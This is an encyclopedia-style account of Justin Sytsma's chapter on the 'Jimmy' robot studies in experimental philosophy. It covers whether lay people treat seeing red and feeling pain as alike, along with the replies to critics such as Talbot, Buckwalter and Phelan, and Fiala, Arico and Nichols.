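# Justin Sytsma's "The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind"

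## The robot experiment behind the chapter, 2008 to 2010

*The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* is a chapter by the philosopher Justin Sytsma in *Current Controversies in Experimental Philosophy* (2014, pages 48 to 64), a collection edited by Edouard Machery and Elizabeth O'Neill. Experimental philosophers use surveys and short experiments to find out what people think about questions that philosophers have usually settled by consulting their own intuitions. The chapter concerns one such experiment, which Sytsma and Machery published in 2010. They told people about Jimmy, a simple robot that moves coloured boxes. People with little or no training in philosophy tended to say that Jimmy saw red but to deny that it felt pain.

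In "You, Robot", the chapter just before Sytsma's, Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols question whether people really think that the robot sees. Sytsma replies with four new studies. He and Machery had concluded from the original result that having experiences does not by itself make it obvious to people that conscious experience, in the special sense philosophers give the phrase, exists. Sytsma wants to defend that conclusion. He is not trying to refute his opponents' theory of how people come to attribute minds to things, and he thinks both views can be true.

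### What philosophers take to be obvious

On the usual philosophical account, mental states as different as seeing red and feeling pain share the property of phenomenal consciousness, which means that there is something it is like to be in them. Philosophers usually include emotions, smells, sounds and mental images as well. They contrast these with states such as believing that a company's profits will rise, which need not feel like anything in particular.

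The term is technical, but many who use it believe that everyone is familiar with what it refers to. The philosopher David Chalmers calls it "the most central and manifest aspect of our mental lives", a line that Sytsma and Machery quote in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* (2009). Wyrwa (2022) collects similar claims in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?* One writer finds it "completely obvious" that consciousness is experience, and another thinks that almost everyone believes there is something it is like to be a hamster and nothing it is like to be a rock.

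Chalmers's "hard problem" is to explain how a brain can produce phenomenal consciousness, and the problem exists only if phenomenal consciousness does. Philosophers seldom argue that it exists. They say that anyone can tell from their own case. Sytsma rejects this claim. In *Phenomenological Obviousness and the New Science of Consciousness* (2009) he also denies that phenomenal consciousness exists, and grants that this denial will be plausible only if he can first show that the phenomenon is not obvious. The robot experiment was therefore part of a larger argument, and Sytsma says in the chapter that he and Machery had "ulterior motives".

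If phenomenal consciousness is obvious to everyone, it should be obvious to lay people, and researchers can test whether it is. They can't ask people about it directly, because ordinary English has no word for it. Reuter points out in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, a review of the field, that people outside universities mostly use "conscious" to mean awake. In a large database of children's conversations, he found only one relevant use of the word, by a nine-year-old reading a story, compared with 4,348 uses of "hurt". Researchers therefore ask about particular states that everyone can name, such as pain, joy or seeing a colour, and look at which ones people group together. If people attribute all phenomenally conscious states to some beings and none to others, they probably have the philosophers' concept, even without a name for it.

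### Corporations and burritos

Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz tried this in 2008 with companies. They asked people to rate how natural sentences about an invented firm, Acme Corporation, sounded on a scale from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Sentences saying the firm believed, intended, wanted, knew or decided something averaged between 5.2 and 6.6. Those saying it felt joy, depression or excruciating pain, had a sudden urge, or vividly imagined a purple square averaged between 2.1 and 4.7. The word "feeling" seemed to matter too. "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling" scored 5.3, while "Acme Corp. is feeling upset" scored 1.9. Knobe and Prinz concluded that ordinary people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness, and that they don't apply it to companies because of what companies are physically made of.

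Sytsma and Machery were not persuaded. Someone with no concept of phenomenal consciousness might still find it odd to call a company joyful, because a company cannot smile, laugh or do the other things that joyful creatures do. To illustrate this, Sytsma and Machery gave students at the University of Pittsburgh a list of sentences about plain behaviour to rate. "Acme Corporation is building a new factory" averaged 6.7 and "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" averaged 1.2. This gap can be explained without appeal to consciousness, and it is about as wide as the gap between sentences about the company's intentions and sentences about its pains.

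Sytsma and Machery also challenged the evidence about "feeling". Of the two sentences about being upset, only the one without "feeling" specified what the company was upset about. When they moved that phrase to the other sentence, "feeling upset about the court's recent ruling" scored 3.9 and "is upset" scored 3.0. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), so it does not establish that "feeling" makes such sentences sound better, but it removes the reason for thinking that it made them sound worse. In another study, a stockbroker defined depression as a slowdown that gives time to reflect on mistakes, then applied the word to Acme. People rated "is depressed" at 4.1 and "is feeling depressed" at 4.0.

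One of Knobe and Prinz's results seems to count against an explanation in terms of bodies and behaviour. When they described a chair that a sorceress had endowed with a mind, people were quite willing to say that it could feel happy or sad (5.6, against 1.8 for Acme), though a chair looks even less like a person than a company does. Sytsma and Machery answered that this chair is a single individual that thinks, makes requests and complains when others carry them out badly, so people can easily imagine it acting happy or sad.

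Asking about companies is a poor way to find out whether lay people have the concept of phenomenal consciousness, but none of this shows that they lack it. Sytsma and Machery concluded that a researcher who wants to credit people with the concept must show that they ascribe phenomenally conscious states to some agents and not to others, and that they are not merely responding to differences in what those agents do or how they work.

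The rule is hard to satisfy because a company is too unlike a person, while an android such as Data from *Star Trek* is so like one that people would probably attribute every kind of mental state to it. Sytsma and Machery chose a simple, non-humanoid robot as a middle case. It was a single individual that could perform a task which, in a human, would indicate seeing red or feeling pain, but it was strange enough that anyone with the philosophers' concept would doubt it had experiences. They admitted that their own objection might still apply, since people could assume that a human has abilities the robot lacks even when a story describes the two as behaving identically. They claimed only that the difference was smaller than before.

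### Jimmy, Timmy and the red box

The result appeared in Sytsma and Machery's *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, which circulated as a preprint in 2009 and came out in *Philosophical Studies* in 2010. Jimmy is a robot with a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms. The picture of Jimmy resembles a slimmed-down Shakey, a robot the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s. Jimmy's human counterpart, Timmy, is an ordinary undergraduate.

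The first study used four vignettes, short stories that participants read before answering a question. In the two about colour, Jimmy or Timmy was in a room with a red, a blue and a green box, and followed instructions to put the red one in front of the door. Participants were then asked "Did Jimmy see red?" or the same question about Timmy. In the two about pain, the task was the same, but the red box gave Jimmy or Timmy an electric shock, and the agent did not try to move it again. Participants were then asked whether the agent felt pain. They answered on a scale from 1 ("Clearly no") through 4 ("Not sure") to 7 ("Clearly yes"), and also explained their answers.

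The participants learn what the agent did from a story that doesn't mention experience. They must decide for themselves whether sorting boxes by colour means that the agent saw, and whether avoiding a box that delivers shocks means that it felt pain.

Sytsma and Machery asked both lay people and people with philosophical training. The philosophers' answers served as a check on the stories. Philosophers have the concept of phenomenal consciousness, and most of them should use it, so they should say that Timmy saw red and felt pain and that Jimmy did neither. If they had said that Jimmy did both, the robot would have been too human for the experiment.

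As expected, people said that Timmy, the human, saw red and felt pain. According to Reuter, lay people gave an average of 5.15 when asked whether Jimmy, the robot, saw red and 2.54 when asked whether he felt pain, which puts the two answers on opposite sides of "Not sure". Philosophers averaged 3.48 on seeing red. That average only leans towards no, so at least some philosophers must have been undecided or even inclined to say yes. The two groups still clearly disagreed about whether Jimmy saw red, but both said that he did not feel pain.

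The earlier studies could hardly have revealed this, because they did not include questions about seeing colours. In 2007 the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people which of two beings, such as a frog and a fetus, was more capable of hunger, fear, planning and other mental states. The answers fell into two clusters that looked much like the philosophers' division between states with and without a phenomenal side. Bryce Huebner's experiments, published in 2010, also left out seeing colours. In one of them, people accepted that a robot which acted just like a human "believes that triangles have three sides" but rejected the idea that it feels happy when it gets what it wants. In *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?*, published in Scientific American in 2008, Knobe reported that Huebner's work and the early work by Sytsma and Machery "arrived at the same basic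 answer". The two do agree about pain and happiness. But Huebner compared beliefs only with pains and emotions, and those comparisons suggest a neat division between thinking and feeling that the answers about seeing red do not fit.

### From the robot to the negative hypothesis

Sytsma and Machery turned the result into an argument against the claim of obviousness. It runs as follows.

1. Seeing red and feeling pain are standard examples of phenomenally conscious states. If phenomenal consciousness exists, both have it.
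2. Suppose that its existence is obvious to people from their own experience of states like these.
3. Then lay people, who see red things and feel pains all the time, will tend to classify mental states as philosophers do. In particular, they will treat seeing red and feeling pain alike. **This step carries the weight.**
4. So lay people should tend to give Jimmy both states or neither.
5. In fact they tend to say that Jimmy sees red and to deny that it feels pain.
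6. So it is doubtful that the existence of phenomenally conscious states is obvious from first-person experience.

Sytsma later calls this conclusion the negative hypothesis. It is a claim about what people can tell from having experiences, and it does not imply that lay people have no experiences or that there is nothing it is like to have a toothache. Sytsma believes that phenomenal consciousness in the philosophers' sense is unreal, but a person could accept all six steps and still think that it exists and takes some training to notice.

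It is fairly natural to think that people would classify Jimmy's states by the shared property if that property were obvious to them. If every headache and every glimpse of a red box presents the same striking feature, people have had thousands of chances to notice it. Those who doubt that a machine could have the feature should then doubt that Jimmy sees red as much as they doubt that Jimmy feels pain. Philosophers, who know about the feature, do lean towards denying that Jimmy does either.

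But a person can notice that two things share a property without sorting by it. Everyone knows that whales and elephants are both very large, yet hardly anyone would conclude that an aquarium that can house one can house the other. Similarly, a lay person might be aware that seeing red and feeling pain both feel like something, and still answer as the participants did, reasoning that Jimmy can see because it has a camera but can't feel pain because it has nothing to feel it with. Sytsma and Machery had conceded this worry about assumed abilities in 2009, and describing Jimmy's behaviour in the same words as Timmy's does not remove it. Lay people may also use "see" more loosely than philosophers do, so that a camera that tells red from green counts as seeing. In either case, the answers about Jimmy would reflect what people believe about robots or what they mean by "see", and would not show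 whether they find it obvious that these states feel like something.

Reuter reports that Sytsma and Machery thought their comparison of philosophers with non-philosophers might well indicate that an education in philosophy changes people's intuitions about consciousness. If it does, philosophers may have learned to see a likeness between red and pain that other people do not find in their experience, as the negative hypothesis would predict. Someone who thinks phenomenal consciousness is obvious can reply that the training only draws attention to what was already there in everyone's experience. A single survey of each group cannot show which explanation is right. The experiment did shift the burden of proof, however. Philosophers had been able to say that everyone recognises phenomenal consciousness and expect no argument, but now they had to explain why people who supposedly recognise it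 answer as if seeing red and feeling pain had so little in common.

### Pleasant and unpleasant states

Sytsma and Machery's first proposal was that lay people sort mental states by valence, meaning whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant for whoever is in it, rather than by whether there is something it is like to be in that state. Pain is unpleasant by its nature, while seeing a red box is normally neither pleasant nor unpleasant. On this account, people deny that Jimmy feels pain because they think nothing can be pleasant or unpleasant for a simple robot, but they accept that it sees red because seeing red doesn't have to be pleasant or unpleasant.

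If the proposal is right, people should also deny that the robot has emotions, and in the second study of the 2010 paper they did tend to deny that Jimmy felt anger. Smell is a better test, because smells can be pleasant, disgusting or neutral while the sense involved stays the same. Sytsma and Machery found that people were more willing to say that a robot smelled something neutral than that it smelled bananas or vomit. That is hard to explain if people think that robots can perceive things but not feel them, since smelling vomit is as much perception as smelling anything else.

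The argument about obviousness depends only on lay people treating seeing red and feeling pain differently, whatever their reason, so it does not require the valence account. Sytsma gave up that account in *Revisiting the Valence Account* (2013) but continued to defend the negative hypothesis.

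## Challenges about reflection, function and valence, 2012 to 2013

Sytsma and Machery had drawn conclusions about what people find obvious in their own experience from what people say about a robot. Within three years, critics had objected that the participants answered too quickly for their answers to matter, and that the answers were about robots rather than experience. Meanwhile, Sytsma was losing confidence in the valence account.

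### Quick answers and considered ones

Brian Talbot made the objection about speed in *The Irrelevance of Folk Intuitions to the "Hard Problem" of Consciousness* (2012). It relies on a common idea in psychology, that people make judgements in two ways. Sytsma's chapter calls them low-road processing, which is fast, automatic and specialised for one kind of subject, and high-road processing, which is slow, deliberate and general-purpose. Talbot argued that the answers about Jimmy came from low-road processing, and that only high-road answers could support the negative hypothesis.

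This has some merit. A fact can be obvious to people without guiding everything they say. Most adults know that the sun does not go round the earth, but they still say that it is going down. Someone who hears that a robot picked out the red box may likewise say that it "saw red" because people talk that way about anything that picks out red boxes. The same person might wonder only on reflection whether there is anything it is like to be the robot. If reflection led lay people to deny that the robot saw red, they would agree with philosophers.

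Sytsma and Machery replied in *On the Relevance of Folk Intuitions* (2012) with three new studies, which Sytsma summarises in the chapter. They revised the story, making the target box blue because a few earlier participants seemed to have taken "sees red" metaphorically. They also cut language that made the robot sound human, and had Jimmy repeat the task on three further days to ease sceptical doubts.

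In one study, participants answered the question about Jimmy and then took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems devised by the psychologist Shane Frederick. Each problem has a tempting wrong answer. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. A high score suggests that a person tends to check their first thoughts. On Talbot's view, people with high scores should have been less willing to say that Jimmy saw blue. Most participants said that he did, and their answers did not correlate with their scores.

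In another study, participants took the test first, on the theory that the problems would put reflective people in a reflective mood before they read about Jimmy. Most of those who solved at least one of the three problems still said that Jimmy saw blue. For the last study, Sytsma and Machery used a finding by Adam Alter and colleagues (2007) that people think more deliberately about a problem when it is hard to read. They handed out the story on an extremely poor printout, and again most people said that Jimmy saw blue.

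None of these measures is very strong. Solving one problem in three is a low bar for counting as reflective, a bad printout might annoy people without making them reflect, and a small study can easily miss a modest correlation. But they are weak in different ways, and with each of them most participants attributed seeing to the robot. Talbot could still say that the participants had not reflected enough. However, the more reflection he asks for, the more it resembles an education in philosophy, and something that people notice only after such an education is hardly obvious from having experiences.

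In all three studies, as Sytsma describes them, participants answered questions about seeing but not about pain. That choice made sense because philosophers and lay people already agreed that Jimmy felt no pain, but it leaves open whether reflection would change what people say about pain.

To answer Talbot, Sytsma and Machery needed these studies to show only that people who reflect give the same answer as the original participants. In the chapter, Sytsma also needs them to show that the original participants were themselves on the high road. The original result would then not contradict Fiala, Arico and Nichols's agency model, which is a theory of the low road. But the three studies can't establish that they were. The original participants may have answered without reflecting, and the low road may lead to the same answer as the high road in cases like this one.

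Sytsma acknowledges this possibility but sets it aside using his opponents' premise that the two kinds of processing should yield different judgements about robots. If they do, and the original answers match those people give when prompted to reflect, the original answers were probably reflective too. He calls this conclusion tentative but assumes it for the rest of the chapter. He also leaves aside doubts about whether the two-road picture fits judgements about minds at all.

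### What the robot is for

Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan raised a more fundamental objection in *Function and Feeling Machines* (2013). They argued that Sytsma and Machery had mistaken people's beliefs about a certain robot for their beliefs about experiences. If a machine were built to find gas leaks, people might readily say that it smells gas but doubt that it ever feels sad, and their reason might be that smelling gas is its job. In that case, we would learn little from their answers about what they take smelling or sadness to be.

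Buckwalter and Phelan ran two experiments, one asking people whether a simple robot smelled things and the other whether it felt emotions. They found that people's willingness to ascribe these states depended on their assumptions about the robot's function, not on whether the states were pleasant or unpleasant.

This counts against the valence account, whose best evidence had been the earlier result about smells. Buckwalter and Phelan tested the same sense and found that valence made no difference. The result about emotions is also a problem for the account, which requires people to assume that nothing can be pleasant or unpleasant for a robot. If the right function makes people more willing to attribute an emotion to a robot, they do not simply assume this.

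Buckwalter and Phelan meant to challenge more than the valence account, as their subtitle, *A Defense of the Philosophical Conception of Subjective Experience*, shows. Whether they also weakened the negative hypothesis depends on why function matters to people.

People may treat a machine's function as evidence about which experiences it has. Some people are born unable to feel pain but see red as well as anyone. Nobody infers from this that seeing red and feeling pain have nothing in common. If lay people think of Jimmy in the same way, the earlier worry about assumed abilities applies again, and their answers do not count against the claim that phenomenal consciousness is obvious.

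But people may not be thinking about experience at all. They may reason that a thing built to pick out colours sees them if it succeeds in picking them out, and that there is no further question to ask. In that case the negative hypothesis still stands and may even gain support, because people would not be recognising a question that philosophers say everybody recognises.

Both readings predict that answers will shift with function, so the shift doesn't show which is right. The reading that helps Buckwalter and Phelan, however, requires lay people to hold the fairly surprising belief that a simple robot with a camera and wheels has conscious experiences of colour. Sytsma and Machery chose such a simple robot to make that belief unlikely, but some people may readily attribute conscious experiences to machines.

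In his 2014 chapter, Sytsma cites this paper only as one of several in which Jimmy appears, and he does not answer it. But by then he had given up the part of his view that the paper most directly threatened.

### From the valence account to the naive account

In *Revisiting the Valence Account*, Sytsma presented new evidence against the proposal he and Machery had made, then evidence for a different one. Wyrwa counts four experiments in the paper and also reports that later results led Sytsma to reject valence as the explanation.

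The original contrast between red and pain could not settle the matter, because the two differ in too many ways. Reuter lists three differences: pains are unpleasant while colour experiences are neutral; pains seem to be in the body while colours seem to be on things around us; and pains are largely private while other people can see the colours we see. The valence account was based on the first difference, and Sytsma's new proposal, which he calls the naive account, is based on the second.

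According to the naive account, lay people tend to think of colours and pains as qualities of things outside the mind. On this view, a box is red whether or not anyone is looking at it. Pain is in the injured part of the body, and can be there even when the person does not feel it. In a footnote to the chapter, Sytsma uses this account to give a simple explanation of the answers about Jimmy. People think that there is red in the room for Jimmy to see with its camera, but they don't think that there is any pain in Jimmy for it to feel. They think a shock puts pain in Timmy's hand but not in a metal arm.

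The explanation requires people to hold some unphilosophical beliefs about colours and pains, but it doesn't require a lay theory about what is pleasant for a robot. Researchers have tested whether people hold these beliefs.

The results for colour are mixed. In a 2010 experiment that Reuter describes, Jonathan Cohen and Shaun Nichols, whom Sytsma answers in the chapter, told people about a human and an alien looking at a ripe tomato in good light. The human calls it red and the alien calls it green. Participants could say that one of them was right and the other wrong, or that there was no fact of the matter. Only 47% said that one of them was right, compared with 69.1% when the disagreement was about an object's shape and 27.5% when it was about taste. Colour fell in between, which one would not expect if people firmly believed that colours belong to objects independently of anyone's mind.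 Roberts, Andow and Schmidtke criticised the experiment's methods and ran their own study in 2014, in which 72.3% gave answers that treated colour as mind-independent. Adams and Hansen (2021) were cautious about both results and complained that researchers rely too much on tomatoes, when people might answer differently about rainbows or mirrors.

This disagreement matters less for Jimmy than it might seem to, because Sytsma's explanation of the answer about seeing requires only that people take the box to be red. The 47% casts doubt on the broader claim that they take its redness to be independent of minds. The box could be red before Jimmy turns its camera on it even if colour depends on minds. Some philosophers, for example, hold that being red means being disposed to look a certain way to observers, and a box can have that disposition while nobody is looking.

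The pain half of the account is more controversial among philosophers, but the evidence for it is better. Most philosophers who write about pain think that having a pain and feeling one are the same thing, so there can be no unfelt or hallucinated pains, and they often add that this is common sense. In *Pain Judgments and T-Tests*, Sytsma traces the idea to Thomas Reid, who wrote in 1785 that "pain, when it is not felt, has no existence". A more recent defender, Christopher Hill, asked informants whether an injured soldier who denies being in pain might really have a severe pain that some fault in the brain keeps out of consciousness. All were inclined to dismiss this as absurd.

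In a study published in 2020, Reuter and Sytsma gave a similar case to a larger group. Seriously injured soldiers keep fighting, act normally and say they feel no pain, and report severe pain only after the battle. Participants chose whether an injured soldier has pain during the battle but does not feel it, or has no pain. Reuter reports that 70.2% chose the unfelt pain, and that about two-thirds rejected the philosophers' view in nearly all of the pair's studies. In an earlier experiment with Dustin Phillips, they described a woman who takes an antidepressant and later seems to feel a pain in her ankle. 65% of participants said it was possible that she had merely hallucinated the pain.

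The wording may have helped produce this result. Someone reluctant to say that a badly wounded soldier "has no pain" has only one other option, and people will grant that many things are possible. Reuter also has evidence from ordinary language that avoids this worry. In a 2011 study of a large collection of English texts, he found that people mostly speak of feeling a pain when it is mild and of having one when it is strong. They similarly use the language of appearance for colours and smells when the impression is faint. He and Sytsma later found the same pattern in German.

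Critics accept that these results count against the philosophers' view but doubt that they support a purely bodily view. Tim Salomons and colleagues (2021) found that what people say about pain depends heavily on context. Others have suggested that the ordinary concept of pain has several strands, or that the word has more than one meaning. Sytsma now agrees that people sometimes treat pains as mental states, and says that researchers still disagree about how the bodily and mental sides of the concept are related. This is a difficulty for the naive account, because a person who thinks of pain sometimes as a condition of the ankle and sometimes as a state of mind could have meant either when answering whether Jimmy felt pain. Studies of wounded soldiers do not show which one people meant.

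The account also does not explain why people would find no pain in Jimmy's arm. They may think that only living flesh can hurt. They may think that nobody would build pain into a machine for moving boxes, which would bring back Buckwalter and Phelan's point about function. Or they may have absorbed the idea that robots have no feelings, in which case the location of pain has little to do with their denial that Jimmy felt it. According to Reuter, both lay people and experts regard emotions as mental states, so the naive account also cannot explain the denial that Jimmy felt anger on the grounds that there was no anger out there for it to feel.

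The naive account works better for smells than its predecessor did, at least if people think of smells as they think of colours. On this account, the stench of vomit is in the air just as a neutral smell is, so a robot that can smell one should be able to smell the other. The account does not explain the gap that Sytsma and Machery reported in 2010, but it fits Buckwalter and Phelan's finding that valence made no difference to what people thought a robot could smell.

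The negative hypothesis did not depend on either account, but the naive account, unlike the valence account, could explain how people have vivid experiences all day and never notice that they are phenomenally conscious. On the naive account, people do notice redness and aches, but they take the redness to belong to the tomato and the ache to belong to the ankle, whereas a philosopher would count both as qualities of experience. In *Attributions of Consciousness*, Sytsma (2014) went on to review the research on whether lay people have the concept of phenomenal consciousness.

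The same evidence also partly supports his critics. Anyone who says that a soldier has a pain without feeling it is distinguishing the pain from the feeling, and the feeling looks very much like what philosophers mean by phenomenal consciousness. Reuter concludes from studies like these that people probably think about phenomenal consciousness much less often than philosophers had assumed. This conclusion is weaker than the negative hypothesis, because people may rarely think about phenomenal consciousness but still find it obvious when they do.

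## The chapter's dispute with Fiala, Arico and Nichols, 2014

Talbot had wanted to set aside the answers about Jimmy because people gave them too quickly. Fiala, Arico and Nichols (2014), in *You, Robot*, needed the answers not to be quick judgements. Their theory of such judgements predicts that participants would feel some pull towards saying that Jimmy felt pain, but most had said that it did not.

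### The agency model

Arico, Fiala and colleagues (2011) proposed this theory, the agency model, in *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness*. On this model, simple cues lead people to categorise a thing as an agent. The cues are eyes or a face, a distinctive way of moving, and behaviour that responds to the thing's surroundings. This categorisation is low-road processing, which is fast and happens without deliberation. It disposes people to attribute a wide range of mental states to the thing, including pains and emotions. Someone who briefly feels sorry for a robot vacuum cleaner stuck under a sofa has this disposition, even if they would deny that the machine suffers.

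*Determinism and attributions of consciousness* (Björnsson and Shepherd, 2020) describes the main evidence, which comes from a timed task. Participants saw pictures of insects, plants, vehicles and natural moving objects, and had to say as fast as they could whether each thing felt pain, happiness or anger. They said yes more often for insects than for anything else, and took longer to say no for insects than for vehicles. Arico and colleagues had predicted this delay, reasoning that a person who is inclined to say yes needs time to overcome the inclination. But people were also slow to say no for plants, which have no faces and don't move around, so there must be other reasons why people are slow to say no.

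In *On the Psychological Origins of Dualism*, Fiala, Arico and Nichols offer a two-process account of this kind to help explain why physical theories always seem to leave out something about consciousness.

Jimmy has at least two of the cues, since it responds to instructions and moves about in a distinctive way. The agency model therefore implies that people will be inclined to think that it feels pain. In *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, Sytsma and Machery (2012) added the third cue by describing Jimmy either with a face, shown with changing expressions on a computer monitor, or without one. Sytsma reports in the chapter that the face made no difference to the overall pattern. Either way, lay people tended to say that Jimmy saw blue and to deny that it felt pain. This seems to count against the agency model, although a fast process triggered by seeing a face may hardly respond to a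 written description of one.

### A disposition that reflection overrides

Fiala and colleagues reply that being disposed to make a judgement is different from making it. People who feel like laughing at a funeral, for example, usually manage not to. Participants in the robot experiment could take their time, so high-road reflection could have overridden whatever the low road had inclined them to say. This defence has some plausibility, because even in the speeded task the disposition often showed up only as a delay before participants answered no.

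If reflection can cancel the disposition without trace, however, then no questionnaire that people fill in at leisure can count for or against the agency model. Fiala, Arico and Nichols have other evidence, including research on how people respond to real robots such as Roombas, which give the low road more cues than a paragraph of text does.

Fiala and colleagues also had to explain why reflection makes people reluctant to attribute pain to robots. Their answer, in the passage that Sytsma quotes, is that our culture treats the inability of robots to feel pain or have emotions as "effectively a platitude", which people will remember if they stop to think. They then infer that such people will resist attributing mental states to robots generally. This inference is a problem because lay people had tended to say that the robot Jimmy saw red.

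The override defence of the agency model does not need this last inference, because a platitude about pain and emotion is enough to explain why people denied that Jimmy felt pain. The broader prediction threatens the negative hypothesis because it would remove the contrast between seeing and pain.

Sytsma answers that the broader prediction does not follow. If everyone believes that robots can't feel pain or have emotions, we should expect people to resist attributing pain and emotions to robots, but we have no reason to expect them to resist attributing sight. The narrower prediction also fits the 2010 results, in which people denied that Jimmy felt pain or anger but accepted that it saw red. Sytsma adds that he and Machery had this platitude in mind when they developed the valence account.

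Sytsma is right about the logic, but his opponents can start from a stronger premise. In a passage quoted by Björnsson and Shepherd, "You, Robot" gives the platitude as "that robots do not have minds". If seeing requires a mind, that premise covers seeing. But it is harder to accept as a platitude. Most of the lay people in the 2010 experiment said that the robot Jimmy saw, so either they did not believe that robots have no minds or they did not think that seeing requires one.

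### The checklist study

Fiala and colleagues suspected that the original question had pushed people towards answering yes, so their case did not rest on the platitude. Suppose a participant thinks that Jimmy registers the colour of the box but does not really see it. If the only question is "Did Jimmy see red?", answering no might suggest that Jimmy couldn't tell the boxes apart. The participant may therefore say yes because it is the most informative answer available, even though it is not strictly accurate.

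Sytsma doubts that people had so few options, since someone with mixed feelings could choose a number near the middle of the seven-point scale. And if many had said yes just to give Jimmy credit for processing information, many should have mentioned it when they explained their answers, but according to Sytsma they did not.

To test their suspicion, Fiala and colleagues reused the two stories about seeing, with a green box as the target, and replaced the question with a list. Participants selected every statement that seemed right to them:

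- Jimmy detected green.
- Jimmy saw green.
- Jimmy located the green box.
- Jimmy identified the green box.
- Jimmy moved the red box.

The last one was meant to catch people who had not read the story properly. Of those who passed this check, 7 of 25 (28%) chose "Jimmy saw green", while 16 of 28 (57%) chose "Timmy saw green". For the robot, fewer people chose "saw" than chose "detected", "located" or "identified". Fiala, Arico and Nichols concluded that most people do not think Jimmy sees, and that the 2010 question had inflated the number who appeared to think he does.

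Sytsma noticed that the answers about the human were very odd. Timmy is a normal undergraduate who has just picked out a green box from three that differ only in colour. Yet 12 of 28 people did not select "Timmy saw green", and only half selected "Timmy detected green". Hardly anyone can have believed that Timmy failed to detect green, so people must have left statements unselected for reasons other than disagreement, and they probably did the same with Jimmy. The 18 people who didn't select "Jimmy saw green" may not all have thought that Jimmy didn't see it. The 2010 question was better on this point, because anyone who thought that Jimmy saw nothing could answer "Clearly no".

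Sytsma suggests several possible problems with the study. The first two statements were about "green" and the rest were about a box, so saying that someone saw a colour rather than a coloured thing may have sounded strange next to the others. The statements were also in a fixed order, with "detected" first. He thinks lay people treat "detect" and "see" as synonyms in a case like this, so some may have selected "detected" and moved on, especially if they suspected that one of the statements had to be false. The samples were small, and some participants were not lay people.

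All this could explain the low numbers, but it does not so easily explain why people chose "saw" twice as often for the human as for the robot, since the list was equally awkward for both. The evidence for that difference is not very strong. Sytsma calls the difference significant, but with the correction he applies to his own tests, it is significant only in a one-tailed test (p = 0.03) and narrowly misses significance in a two-tailed test (p = 0.06).

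### Sytsma's four studies

Sytsma then reran the study four times, changing the list as he went. His participants, recruited through the website Philosophical Personality, were adult native English speakers with little or no training in philosophy. Each read about either Jimmy or Timmy in the revised story from the reply to Talbot, which had a blue box and repeated trials.

**The first study** kept his opponents' wording and order but replaced "green" with "blue", and it added a true statement about moving the blue box as a second attention check. Ninety people passed the checks. Of these, 21 of 50 (42%) chose "Jimmy saw blue", and 27 of 40 (67.5%) chose "Timmy saw blue". The share who said that Timmy detected blue also rose, to 72.5%.

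The 42% is higher than Fiala, Arico and Nichols's 28%, but the difference is not significant (p = 0.18). Sytsma points out that 42% is also not significantly below half, which is true but shows little. He links the rise to a larger sample made up only of lay participants. A larger sample makes a percentage more reliable, but not more likely to be higher. The story had also changed, and a robot may seem more able to see if it gets the right box day after day than if it gets it once.

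The robot was still 25 points below the human, a significant difference by the test that Sytsma uses elsewhere (p = 0.03). So the study that most resembles his opponents' reproduces their contrast between robot and human.

In the second study, Sytsma changed the first two statements to "detected the blue box" and "saw the blue box", to match the others. One hundred people passed the checks. Slightly more than half chose "Jimmy saw the blue box" (29 of 53, or 55%, as inferred from the statistics). Sytsma stresses that this is significantly more than in his opponents' study (p = 0.02), but the two studies differed in story and participants as well as wording. Comparing the result with his own first study isolates the effect of the wording, and that rise, from 42% to 55%, is not significant.

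The third study kept the new wording but put "saw" first and "detected" fourth. Eighty-five people passed the checks, and a majority of those who read about Jimmy again chose "saw". The reported test is consistent with a group of 42, in which 24 people chose one of these two verbs and 27 chose the other, so either 57% or 64% chose "saw".

Sytsma points out that there was no significant difference between the two verbs. If people thought that "saw" went too far and "detected" was about right, "detected" should have been well ahead. But with only 42 participants, the test could have missed a modest lead in the wider population.

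For the fourth study, Sytsma followed a suggestion from Shaun Nichols and removed "detected" from the list. 127 people passed the checks. Judging from the statistics, 44 of the 64 who read about Jimmy (69%) chose "Jimmy saw the blue box". This is the only one of the four studies for which Sytsma reports a share significantly above half (p = 0.002).

### How much the four studies prove

Sytsma orders the five results, which rise steadily from 28% to 69%, and takes this rise to confirm that lay people are generally willing to say that the robot sees. The increase from his first study to his fourth is statistically significant, so the make-up of the list affects how many people choose "saw". But no single step in the rise is significant, so we can't tell from the data which of the changes was responsible.

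Björnsson and Shepherd call the results ambiguous, because people endorsed the statement more often for the human and the figures for the robot "hover at around 50%". That is a fair description of the first two studies and possibly the third, but it understates the result of the fourth.

The fourth study is therefore important, but its list left out "detected", the word that Fiala, Arico and Nichols had most reason to include. They had objected that people could not say that Jimmy registered a colour without saying that it saw the colour, and "detected" gave them a way to do so. Without that option, some people who would have chosen "detected" may have chosen "saw" instead, and the 69% would then be inflated for the same reason as the original result.

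Sytsma replies that "identified" and "located" were still available. The boxes differed only in colour, so identifying the blue one required telling colours apart. Anyone who wanted to credit Jimmy with only that could select "identified" without selecting "saw". Most people selected "saw" anyway, so it is hard to argue that they did so because they had no other way to describe what Jimmy had done.

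Participants may still have meant very little by "see". Someone who uses the word loosely will select both statements, and rearranging the list won't reveal that loose use. The four studies are evidence about which sentences people accept, but they support the negative hypothesis only if those sentences are about the kind of seeing that philosophers count as phenomenally conscious.

The four studies also did not include a question about pain. The argument from the robot experiment depends only on a contrast between seeing and feeling pain, so it could still hold if only 42% say that Jimmy sees, provided that far fewer say that it feels pain. It could also hold despite the gap between Jimmy and Timmy, since nobody claimed that people are as sure of a robot's sight as of a student's. The study with the face is more useful here than any of the four, because it covered both states and replicated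 the original contrast.

### Whether both sides can be right

Sytsma ends by arguing, correctly, that the agency model and the negative hypothesis are compatible. A person can believe both that faces and movement dispose people to attribute minds and that people cannot tell just from having experiences that phenomenal consciousness exists. In *Current Controversies in Experimental Philosophy*, a 2015 review of the collection, Al-Saleh treats the controversy as resolved on these terms.

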